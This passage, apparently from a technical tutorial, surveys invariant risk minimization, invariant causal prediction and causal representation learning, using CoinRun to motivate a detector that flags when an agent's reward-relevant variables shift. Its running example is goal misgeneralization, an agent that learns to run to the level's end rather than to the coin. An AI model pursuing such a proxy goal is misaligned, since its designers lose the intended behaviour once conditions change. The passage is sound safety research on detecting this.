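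The derivative measures how the loss in one environment would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero, no such rescaling would reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for a nonzero derivative.

When the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is the average of Φ² − ΦR. For 0.5C, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in both environments. For 0.7E, it is −0.07 in the 90% environment, so a larger multiple of E would reduce the error there. In the 80% environment it is +0.07, so a smaller multiple would reduce the error.

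The size of λ matters. The pooled predictor has derivatives of −0.042 and +0.042, so its squared terms sum to only 0.0036. Its total training loss is 0.314 lower than that of 0.5C. The pooled predictor therefore has a lower objective than 0.5C unless λ is above about 87, and nothing in the training loss indicates that λ should be so large.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, using nearly the same percentages as before. They labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

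| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The network trained on pooled data did far worse than guessing in the test because it had learned to predict from colour. IRMv1 was less accurate in training, but in the test it reached most of the accuracy a network could achieve without colour. The colour correlation had the same direction in both of its training environments and was reversed only in the test.

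This is the best case for the method because the researchers built the data so that exactly one correlate varied, and they knew which environment each example came from.

### Correlates that look invariant

A combination of unstable features can look stable if there are too few training environments. Suppose two features have averages of 2 and 1 in rewarded cases in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. In unrewarded cases the averages have the opposite signs, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each feature's relation to the reward changes between the environments, but their sum averages 3 in rewarded cases in both, so comparing the two environments can't distinguish the sum from a cause. In a new environment where the rewarded averages are −1 and −2, the relation reverses, and a higher sum indicates no reward. A third training environment with rewarded averages of 2 and 2 would reveal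 that the sum is unstable, because it would average 4 there, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same average in all three.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) turns this into a theorem. In its model, each case has a label of +1 or −1, invariant features whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features whose averages and spread depend on the environment. An observation is a mixture of all these features, and they could in principle be recovered from it. The learner has unlimited data from each environment, so no failure can come from a small sample.

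IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if the mixing is linear and there are more environments than environmental features. If there are at least as many environmental features as environments, IRM's solution relies on those features, and some predictor that uses only environmental features has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

In this model, a designer with ten sets of levels could rule out at most nine environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case that also requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

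The result for nonlinear mixing is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that there is a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. In an environment far enough from the training ones, however, it makes the same predictions as pooled training on almost all inputs. If the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The method is safe from this failure only if the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments, and in that case pooled training would do well too.

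This theorem, like the one on minimax regret, concerns which predictors the objective allows. It doesn't show that training a network would produce this predictor. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the network can memorise which environment an input came from. If environments differ only in how often the coin moves, their game levels overlap almost completely. The linear result seems more serious for CoinRun because it doesn't need such a contrived construction.

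### How the penalty can prefer the correlate

The gradient penalty can fail even with a single correlate and enough environments. Kamath and colleagues change the numbers in the noisy-coin example so that the cause agrees with the reward 90% of the time, while the correlate agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The cause now predicts the reward better than the correlate does, which should make the problem easier. They compare pooled training, the full IRM constraint and the simplified constraint, which requires the derivative to be zero.

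| Predictor | Correlate agrees 80% | Correlate agrees 75% | Correlate agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero derivative | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified constraint produces a predictor that does worse in the new environment than one trained on the pooled data. When the cause and the correlate agree, it predicts 0.956 in their shared direction, which is too high for either training environment. When they disagree, it predicts only 0.294 in the direction of the cause, which is too low for either. The two errors cancel on average, so the derivative is zero even though the predictor depends on the correlate.

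Adding more environments would not rule out this predictor. The average of Φ² − ΦR is linear in the correlate's reliability, so if it is zero at two levels of reliability, it is zero at all of them. The constraint holds even in the environment where the correlate agrees 10% of the time and the predictor has more than twice the loss of full IRM.

The full constraint avoids this failure because it allows any predictor on top of the representation, including one that could correct the two errors separately. But it always permits at least two invariant predictors here, the constant one and the one that uses the cause. When several useful invariant predictors exist, IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss, and Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which that predictor generalises worse than another invariant one. The constraint is also fragile with finite data. A cause that agrees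 with the reward 75% of the time might agree in 74% of one sample and 76% of the next, so applying the constraint strictly would exclude it.

### A fixed coin leaves nothing to compare

If the coin is always at the end of the level, CoinRun's levels are effectively one environment. A designer might try to create several by splitting the data. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's guarantee still holds if the split depends on a variable that the target doesn't influence, such as one fixed before the target occurs. The designer could therefore split CoinRun levels by length, but not by whether the agent earned the reward, since the reward is the target.

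But a legitimate split doesn't help, because contact with the coin (K) and arrival at the end (E) still never differ. ICP accepts both {K} and {E}, and their intersection is empty. For IRM, the predictors 10K and 10E are both invariant and have zero loss. The same holds for groups that differ in wall colour, enemies or difficulty.

Two level generators would be enough, one displacing the coin in 2% of levels and the other in 10%. Given K, the reward is the same under both, but reaching the end is less reliably rewarded under the generator that moves the coin more often. ICP would then return K, as long as reward is more frequent under one generator than the other.

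In that case, however, a reward predictor trained on the pooled data would also find K, because 10K fits every level perfectly and 10E doesn't. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that pooled training can find the invariant predictor if some predictor has zero error in every environment. The invariance methods can improve on pooled training when the reward is noisy, or when the recorded variables don't fully determine it, so that a correlate can predict it better than its causes do.

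### Whether causal predictors transfer better

The theory suggests that predictors built on causes should hold up better in new settings, but large comparisons on ready-made datasets have mostly failed to find this.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared pooled training with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images. Each collection contained several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one held out, which took 45,900 networks in all. With any one rule for choosing training settings, no method's average accuracy was more than one percentage point above that of pooled training.

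The choice of settings made a large difference on the coloured digits, one of the seven collections. The accuracies are averages across the different choices of hidden domain.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

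IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could check its settings against the hidden domain. The earlier calculation with λ suggests why. A predictor that uses the colour scores well on held-out data from the training environments, so choosing λ by that score leads to a value too small to discourage using the colour. A designer preparing for an unknown change has no data from the hidden domain to check the settings against.

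In the other six collections, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge. These collections are therefore a weak test of methods designed to handle changing correlations.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares sets of features rather than the special methods. Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features by how likely each was to influence the target. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and past smoking. Obesity was classed as "arguably causal", because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight. High blood pressure was classed as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes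 it.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were at least as accurate as models that used only causal features, within statistical error. This held in both the training domains and the new domain. The models with every feature also lost no more accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. In seven tasks, models restricted to the clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal features.

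ICP was run on six of these tasks and returned a cause in only one. IRM and four related methods were tested on eight tasks and never outperformed ordinary models that used only the arguably causal features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt labelled causal didn't behave as causes should. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most between domains had been labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong, or unrecorded variables influenced both these features and the target. We can therefore learn little from Nastl and Hardt's study about what would happen if one knew all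 the causes.

That is a fair criticism of how the theory was tested, but it supports the practical conclusion, because a designer of a real system will also have an incomplete list of causes and some unrecorded influences. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and only cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in data of this kind.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which a causal predictor does better once the effect of the other features changes sign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formula adds the "non-causal" features directly into the target. If we read the formula as a causal rule, those features are direct causes of the target, and the simulated change is a mechanism shift.

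The noisy coin example shows that a correlate can be unstable and still worth using. The pooled predictor's loss rises steadily as the light becomes less reliable, but it exceeds the causal predictor's loss of 0.375 only when the light agrees with the reward less than about 70% of the time. At 75% agreement, which never occurred in training, the pooled predictor still does better. A causal predictor does better only if the shift is large, and most of the shifts in the 16 tasks may have been too small for that.

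### A few rewards from the new setting

If we have some labelled examples from the new setting, we don't have to decide in advance whether to trust the correlate. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies how much partial causal knowledge helps in this case.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer and is trained on one group of patients but used on another. Two of its features are causes of the disease and two are symptoms. Skin tone differs between the groups and changes how one symptom appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom changes too. This leaves two candidate sets of features, the causes alone and the causes with the second symptom. If that symptom is stable across the groups, the larger set predicts better.

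Their procedure works as follows:

1. Train one model on the plentiful old data for each candidate set.
2. Split the labelled examples from the new setting in half, and train a model from scratch on one half.
3. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of the new model. If none is left, use the new model.
4. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into an average, discard those far from it, and repeat until nothing changes.

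Step 3 guards against the danger that old data make the model worse than it would have been without them.

Whether this helps depends on the margin, the difference in squared error between the best candidate and the others in the new setting. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a margin of order

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{number of labelled examples}}$$

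is enough, provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't changed too drastically. With 8 candidates and 50 examples, this comes to about 0.04, leaving aside constants. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples could require a margin of about 0.2. They also prove that no procedure can reliably exploit margins much smaller than the first figure.

In the noisy coin example, the formula requires far fewer rewards when the shift is large. If the light agrees with the reward only 10% of the time in the new setting, the causal predictor's advantage over the pooled one is so large that a handful of rewards should be enough to reveal it. If the light agrees 70% of the time, it would take on the order of a hundred, but choosing the wrong predictor would then do almost no harm. Kostin and colleagues likewise show that large structural shifts produce large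 margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when a shift could do the most harm.

Their work also suggests a better use of ICP, which is to keep all the accepted subsets as candidates and use the new rewards to choose between them. They note that ICP's output is often empty in practice, because the environments are too similar or an unrecorded variable influences the target. But the accepted subsets include one that will be invariant in the new setting, as long as the rule for the target stays the same.

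### From predictors to policies

An agent's choices affect how its features relate to the reward, which complicates comparing environments. Invariant policy learning deals with this in the simplest case, the contextual bandit, where an agent sees some features, takes one action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect what it sees next. The aim is to find a policy based on features that predict the same distribution of reward in every environment when the agent follows that policy.

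The recorded data usually come from a different policy than the one being tested, so they have to be reweighted. If the old policy took an action in 20% of cases with given features and the new one would take it in 60%, each recorded case with those features and that action counts three times. One can then test the reweighted rewards for invariance, much as ICP does.

In CoinRun, an action also determines the agent's next position, so a test for such a game has to cover both state transitions and the reward, as the work on block MDPs does.

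### Using the comparison in a detector

All these comparisons need rewards from each environment, so a designer has to run them before deployment or after the agent has already acted. They can't serve as the alarm, but the designer can use them to decide which variables the alarm should monitor.

For that purpose, the union of ICP's accepted subsets is more useful than their intersection. The intersection rarely includes a false cause but often leaves out real ones, and a detector that omits a real cause can miss a dangerous change. The true set S\* is among the accepted subsets with probability at least 1 − α, so their union contains every cause in S\* with at least that probability. In the first version of the noisy-coin example, where the intersection was empty, the union is {C}. The union will usually also include irrelevant features, since adding the wall colour to the true causes doesn't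 make a subset fail the invariance test. Tests on the trained policy can remove these features.

ICP searches only for the parents of the reward, but a detector also needs the more distant ancestors. To find them, one can run ICP again with contact as the target and earlier variables as features. If the environments vary enough, this should identify the positions of the coin and the agent.

A rejected feature that predicts the reward well in each environment, but not in the same way, may only correlate with it. The feature might also be an indirect cause, because Peters and colleagues show that a set of features can fail the test if it contains indirect causes in place of direct ones or leaves out some direct causes. Either way, the feature is worth trying in a test like the one that moved the coin.

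A correlate can be useful for predicting the reward and still not belong in the detector. Suppose an agent heads for the noisy coin and ignores the light. If the light's reliability falls from 80% to 72%, a detector that monitors the light and the reward together would eventually raise an alarm, although the agent's behaviour is unaffected. This detector should leave out the light, even though it still helps predict the reward.

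In the original CoinRun, if a predictor of reward already has contact with the coin as an input, adding whether the agent has reached the end of the level doesn't make it more accurate. The detector should still monitor the end of the level when the agent is one that runs there.

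## Recovering causal variables from raw observations

A program that plays CoinRun receives a grid of coloured pixels, and no single pixel gives the coin's position. Comparing environments can show that contact with the coin causes the reward, but only after contact has been computed from the pixels. The pixels themselves can't serve as the causal variables, because intervening on a single pixel generally has no useful meaning, as Moran and Aragam (2026) note in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*.

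Someone who already suspects that the coin and the end of the level matter can label some pictures by hand and train a network to predict the two positions, or read the positions from the game's memory. Causal representation learning deals with the harder case, where nobody has listed the variables. It aims to learn both the variables and the causal graph that connects them from the observations.

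### Two descriptions of the same pictures

Suppose hidden variables z₁, …, z_d determine each picture x through some function g, so that x = g(z). A network called the encoder turns the picture back into numbers ẑ₁, …, ẑ_d. The variables are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if every encoder that fits unlimited data perfectly satisfies

$$\hat z_i = a_i\, z_{\pi(i)}$$

for some reordering π and some nonzero numbers aᵢ. One output may then be the coin's position in unfamiliar units, or measured from the other side, but it can't be a blend of the coin's position and something else. Results for nonlinear models usually allow any invertible function of a single variable in place of the factor aᵢ.

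These ambiguities do little harm to a detector, because reordering or rescaling the variables doesn't change a distance score measured in standard deviations. The builder still has to find out which output represents the coin, for example by changing one output at a time and looking at the image that a second network, the decoder, produces from the result.

Pictures alone don't get us even this far. Let z₁ be the coin's position and z₂ the brightness of the background, and suppose they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

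$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new variables are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that turns the axes back before drawing produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so we cannot tell from any amount of data whether z or u is the right description. Moran and Aragam give this argument for linear models, where any rotation works. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a general version for unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to separate such variables without labels or other help. They showed that for any set of independent variables, infinitely many alternatives that thoroughly mix them generate the same observations.

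Such a mixture makes a watch list useless, because a shift in the background can produce the same score as a shift in the coin. Suppose the background is six standard deviations brighter than average while the coin is in its average place. A detector that monitors only z₁ gives a squared distance of 0, as it should. A detector that monitors only u₁ gives 18, and it would also give 18 if the coin were six standard deviations out of place and the background were average. Monitoring both u₁ and u₂ gives 36 in either case.

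### Single interventions, time and actions

One remedy is to restrict the model. In a linear model with independent variables, the rotation argument works only for normal distributions, so other distributions can make the variables identifiable. Another is to assume that each variable has at least two anchor features, observed quantities that depend on that variable alone. Neither assumption suits the coin, because its position isn't independent of the length of the level, and any pixel that can show the coin can also show the background.

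The alternative is to use data from several environments that differ through interventions on the hidden variables. Some of these interventions are soft, meaning they change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. Most results from 2023, including one by Squires and colleagues, assume that each environment changes a single hidden variable and that every variable changes in at least one environment. The number of environments needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of variables, with about 100 needed for 100 variables.

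*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares what these results recover from soft interventions. Squires and colleagues' linear model recovers each variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors, and it shows which variables are upstream of which but not which arrows are direct. The recovered position of the coin might therefore be mixed with the length of the level, and a parent of reward might be indistinguishable from a more distant ancestor. The second ambiguity is acceptable in a detector, because its watch list needs both parents and ancestors.

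An agent's data also have an order in time. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of successive pictures and a record of which variables someone intervened on in between, but not their new values. A network assigns each of its outputs to one variable. It predicts an output's next value from the previous picture's variables and whether someone intervened on the assigned variable. If an output assigned to the coin also encoded some information about brightness, it would jump when someone changed the brightness, and the network couldn't predict the jump.

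They prove that this can fail if two variables are only ever intervened on together, or never intervened on at all. Their example is a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions both follow normal distributions, so any two perpendicular axes describe its motion equally well. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the end of the level are likewise never intervened on separately.

CITRIS also recovers only the part of a variable that the intervention changes. If a level editor moves the coin from one platform to another but keeps its position relative to the platform, the method can assign "which platform" to the coin, but not "where on the platform".

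*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) uses the agent's actions and does not require known targets. It assumes that each variable behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the action affects it. For each variable, the network learns a yes-or-no switch that may depend on the previous state as well as the action. For example, an arm's movement affects a cup only if the cup is in its path.

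The switches rule out the rotation. Suppose one action raises the mean of z₁ by 1, another raises the mean of z₂ by 1, a third does both, and a fourth does neither. The mean of z₁ takes two values, 0 and 1. The means of u₁ and u₂ each take three values: 0, 0.71 and 1.41 for u₁, and −0.71, 0 and 0.71 for u₂. One switch can't produce three values.

Every variable must respond to the actions in its own pattern. Four actions allow 16 patterns of yes and no. Two of these are constant, and the other 14 form seven pairs of opposites. Each pair counts as one pattern, so four actions can be enough for seven variables. In general, ⌊log₂ d⌋ + 2 actions can be enough for d variables, or eight actions for 100 variables, provided that the patterns don't depend on the previous state. The effects must also vary enough. If the noise is Gaussian with constant spread, for instance, the effect of an action has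 to depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable.

In CoinRun, no action moves the coin or the end of the level, so neither has a pattern of its own. Causal variables are much easier to recover when, for example, a robot arm can push a cup and a bowl separately. BISCUIT recovered them accurately on three datasets modelled on robotics.

CITRIS and BISCUIT both assume that variables influence one another only from one frame to the next. *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* points out that a camera may record frames more slowly than many effects occur. Those effects then seem instantaneous, and results that rely on this assumption no longer hold. For example, whether the agent touches the coin depends on where the agent is in the same frame. The paper's method, iCITRIS, allows instantaneous effects but again requires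 known intervention targets.

### Interventions on several unknown variables

Outside the laboratory, a change often affects several variables at once. This can be an advantage, as Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* for the linear model

$$x = Bz, \qquad z = A^{\top}z + \nu$$

Here A contains the strengths of the causal arrows, ν is independent noise, and the unknown matrix B turns the hidden variables into a longer list of observed numbers. Each environment holds an unknown set of variables constant. The observations then vary in fewer directions, and the method compares the remaining directions across environments.

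For every pair of variables, one environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The method also needs data without interventions, recorded under two noise levels whose ratio differs from variable to variable. Under these conditions, the variables, the graph, B and the intervention targets are identifiable up to order and scale.

About log d environments are enough for d variables. Each variable has a list of the environments that hold it constant, and the condition on pairs of variables means that no list may contain all of another. Different lists of the same length satisfy this condition. Five environments form ten pairs, so seven variables can each have a different pair. Nine environments are enough for 100 variables, because there are 126 ways to choose four environments from nine.

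Lee and colleagues also give error bounds for finite data, which are rare in this field. The only earlier bound they know of is for single-variable interventions, and its error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

Unfortunately, a game's picture is a nonlinear function of the coin's position. Averaging two pictures with the coin in different places gives a picture with two faint coins. If the function were linear, the average would show one coin halfway between them.

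Ng and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible relation between the variables and the picture, and soft interventions on unknown sets of variables, but they assume more about the variables themselves. In one of their theorems, each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. The logarithm of the joint density then has constant curvature in the direction of any variable without children, which helps to identify such a variable. Its parents are the variables that remain related to it when all the others are known. One can then remove it and repeat the argument for the rest.

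The theorem requires many environments with sufficiently different distributions. For n variables, one of its two conditions requires 2n + m + 1 environments, where m is the number of pairs that are joined by an arrow or have a child in common. The seven-variable graph of a CoinRun level has m = 9, so this condition requires 24 environments, and the other requires more. Even then, a variable can remain mixed with any parent that also directly influences all its children. The coin's position would be recovered unmixed, because the length of the level influences contact only through the coin's position. Arrival at the end has no children, so it could remain mixed with its parents, the positions of the agent and the end.

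| Result | What it requires | In a game | On a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear model; changes to one variable at a time | An editor could make the changes, but the pictures aren't linear | Unlikely with camera images |
| CITRIS | Known targets; no effects within a frame; pictures that reveal every variable | Feasible if the editor records its changes and the whole level is in view | Feasible if the log shows which object each command moved |
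| BISCUIT | Known actions; a separate response pattern for each variable; no effects within a frame | Possible for the agent's own motion, but not for the coin | Plausible for objects the arm can move separately |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear model; environments that hold sets of variables constant | An editor could hold them constant, but the pictures aren't linear | More plausible for simple sensors than for cameras |
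| Ng and colleagues | Many varied environments; continuous variables with noise | Fails for yes-or-no variables such as contact | Possible for continuous quantities, though hard to verify |

None of these results can separate the coin from the end of the level if their positions never vary separately. Ng and colleagues even require every combination of values to be possible. Extra outputs don't help either, since Lippe and colleagues usually give BISCUIT more outputs than there are variables and expect the spare ones to carry no information after training. A network trained on ordinary levels could therefore use one output for both positions and have no way to represent a coin placed away from the end of the level.

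Levels with displaced coins would fix this, and most of these methods don't need to know the reward in those levels. That helps a builder who can generate them but doesn't trust the reward written for them.

### Testing which variables cause the reward

Suppose the encoder has recovered the right variables. The next step is to find out which of them cause the reward. In a factored MDP, the state is a list of separate variables, and each variable's next value depends on some of the present ones. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn this graph with a conditional-independence test for every possible arrow. If u stands for the present state variables and actions, and v for the next state variables and outcomes, the rule is

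$$u_i \in \mathrm{PA}(v_j) \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

In words, uᵢ is a parent of vⱼ if it still carries information about vⱼ once we know all the other inputs. The outcomes can include a reward whose formula is unknown. Inputs come before outcomes, so we know the direction of each arrow. To explain the agent's decisions, Yu and colleagues join the arrows into chains that lead from an action to later rewards. A detector could trace the arrows back from the reward to find the ancestors it needs.

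Such tests assume faithfulness, so they treat independence in the data as a sign that an arrow is missing. Two other papers state this assumption explicitly and use it to show that the arrows from state variables to reward are identifiable: *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

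The coin example violates faithfulness. The inputs are contact K and arrival E, and the reward is 10K. To test whether K is a parent of the reward, we hold E fixed. K always equals E in ordinary training levels, so this also fixes K, and K adds no further information about the reward. The rule therefore rejects K as a parent, and it rejects E for the same reason, so the reward appears to have no cause.

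If the inputs are positions instead, the rule excludes those of the coin and the end of the level but keeps the agent's, because reward still depends on it when the other two are fixed. In the resulting graph, reward depends only on the agent's position.

Suppose K and E each equal 1 with probability 0.5. If they are independent, K adds 0.69 nats of information about the reward once we know E. If they agree 99% of the time, it adds 0.056 nats, and if they always agree, it adds none.

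Encoder errors can make the test pick the wrong cause of reward. Suppose the coin is always at the end, and the encoder reads arrival perfectly but misreads contact in one frame out of a hundred. The noisy reading of contact adds nothing to a prediction of reward that already uses arrival, but arrival improves a prediction based on the noisy reading because it corrects the misread frames. The test therefore identifies arrival as the only parent of reward. This could easily happen in practice, since a coin covers far fewer pixels than a wall.

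A simple check for the first kind of failure is to train one model to predict the reward from the parents that the test returned, and another to predict it from all the variables. If the second is much more accurate, the test has probably discarded a cause because some other variable duplicates it. The builder can then look for variables that the rest predict almost perfectly, and try to separate those in new levels. The check won't detect the misread coin, because arrival alone predicts the training reward perfectly.

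A wrong graph can also do harm during training. Cao, Feng and colleagues use their graph to find variables that seem to have no influence on the reward, then create extra data by swapping the values of those variables between recordings without changing the reward. If the method correctly discarded the end of the level, the swaps would produce levels where the coin and the end are apart and the coin still brings the reward. If it discarded the coin instead, the artificial data would reward the agent for reaching the end without the coin. The method improved learning across 39 control tasks, but this result doesn't show how it would handle two features that always occur together.

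Yang and colleagues use CoinRun as their running example, but keep the coin at the end of the level. Their network predicts observations and rewards, and learns a binary mask marking which variables affect each. When a new task arrives, they first try to explain it by adjusting a few numbers that describe changes in the observations, the transitions or the reward. If the prediction error stays high, they add new hidden variables. Moving the coin would presumably require a new variable if the network had used a single variable for both the coin's position and the end of the level.

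### How much separation a detector needs

Cao and colleagues, whose 2024 work separated state from noise, argue that reinforcement learning doesn't need this much precision. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ would work just as well for an optimal policy as z₁ and z₂. They add that the independence assumptions behind finer separation often fail in real tasks, and that a single picture often doesn't determine the state. When it doesn't, they replace the state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given everything the agent has seen and done.

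They are right about the policy, and about a detector that scores its variables jointly, as long as those variables exclude irrelevant features such as brightness. Separating the variables more finely helps explain an alarm, because it shows whether the coin is in an unfamiliar place or has only been separated from the end of the level.

But their approach doesn't solve the coin problem. They require that the state contain no redundancy, so that any two different states differ in value under at least one policy. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the end, so one number gives both positions. An encoder that reads this number from the wall preserves the training rewards and transitions as well as one that reads it from the coin.

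A second objection to relying on recovered variables is that a model can fit its data and still make wrong predictions about real interventions, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Their main example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In a stylised model, a heart disease score equals twice the LDL minus the HDL, plus noise. If LDL and HDL vary independently by the same amount, the score rises by half a unit on average for each unit of total cholesterol. But a treatment that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and one that adds a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. No single prediction can be right for raising total cholesterol by one unit, because the effect depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

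They give a similar example with rewards. A person can go to any of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. If the person picks positions at random, going left brings +1 two thirds of the time. But a person who always goes left by walking to position 2 gets −1 every time. "Left or right" therefore predicts reward well when positions are picked at random, but the effect of choosing a side depends on which position the person takes on that side.

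Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that identifiability doesn't guarantee correct predictions about interventions, even if every training environment changed only one variable. The guarantee also requires assumptions about all the actions someone might take later. A detector can flag an unusual value without predicting its effects, so this limitation matters more for interpreting an alarm than for raising one. Before trusting a recovered "coin position", a builder should move the coin in several ways, such as along the floor, onto a platform and behind an obstacle, and check that both the variable and the reward change as predicted.

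A detector faces a further difficulty because it has to work on pictures unlike those in training. Two models may agree on every condition in the data and disagree on a new one. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, work out when agreement carries over. They compare the distribution of the hidden variables under each condition with their distribution under a reference condition, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

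$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$$

Here c stands for the hidden variables, a for the condition and a₀ for the reference condition. If two models agree on the observed conditions, an invertible map between their hidden variables makes these log ratios match under those conditions. The models agree on a new condition exactly when the same map also makes the log ratios match under that condition.

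Suppose the data include ordinary levels, levels with a displaced coin, and dark levels. If displacing the coin and darkening the level each add a fixed term to the log ratio in both models, then models that agree on each change separately also agree on dark levels with displaced coins. If the data contain no displaced coins, there is no displacement term to add, and the models may represent a displaced coin differently in their hidden variables.

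### What robust behaviour implies about an agent

A good agent may already contain a causal model that the detector could use, so we might not need to build one. Richens and Everitt prove that under some conditions the agent must contain one. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, we can determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the ancestors of utility if we know the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions on its environment.

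A guessing game shows how behaviour can reveal a probability. A coin lies behind the left door with an unknown probability p and otherwise behind the right one. The agent can't see it, and wins a point by naming the correct door. Now suppose that with probability q, someone moves the coin to the left door, and the agent knows q. The chance of finding it on the left is

$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

An optimal agent switches from "right" to "left" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The proof uses many such switching points to recover every probability in the graph.

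If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, although weak causal arrows may not be recovered. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under all these shifts.

The theorem has two restrictions that matter for CoinRun. It covers only decisions, such as naming a door or classifying a picture, that don't change anything else that affects utility. This excludes an agent that runs through a level, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended. The theorem also requires at least one ancestor of utility to be hidden from the agent. If the agent could observe them all, the same policy would be optimal under every shift, and we couldn't learn from its choices how the variables influence one another.

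"Learned a causal model" also has a weak meaning here, which is that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices under many different interventions. The network need not contain a unit for the coin's position that a detector could read.

Most importantly, the theorem assumes an agent that has already adapted to a large set of shifts. An agent trained only on ordinary levels does badly as soon as the coin moves, so we can't conclude from the theorem that it has learned what causes its reward. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training on a simple reward signal needn't produce a causal model, and can't do so if the training data don't determine one. The theorem's more informative implication is that if the data don't determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good behaviour under all these shifts without further assumptions.

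Networks can still learn useful variables without any such guarantee. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model that was trained to predict legal moves in Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. Othello games constantly produce boards that differ in a few squares and therefore in their legal moves. In ordinary CoinRun levels, however, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent gains nothing in training by representing the two separately.

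## Building and calibrating the novelty score

If an agent's network has no separate representation of the coin, a detector built on that network may fail to detect that the coin has moved. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun by letting an agent ask an expert for help whenever its situation looked unfamiliar and measuring how often it got the coin.

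### An agent that asks for help

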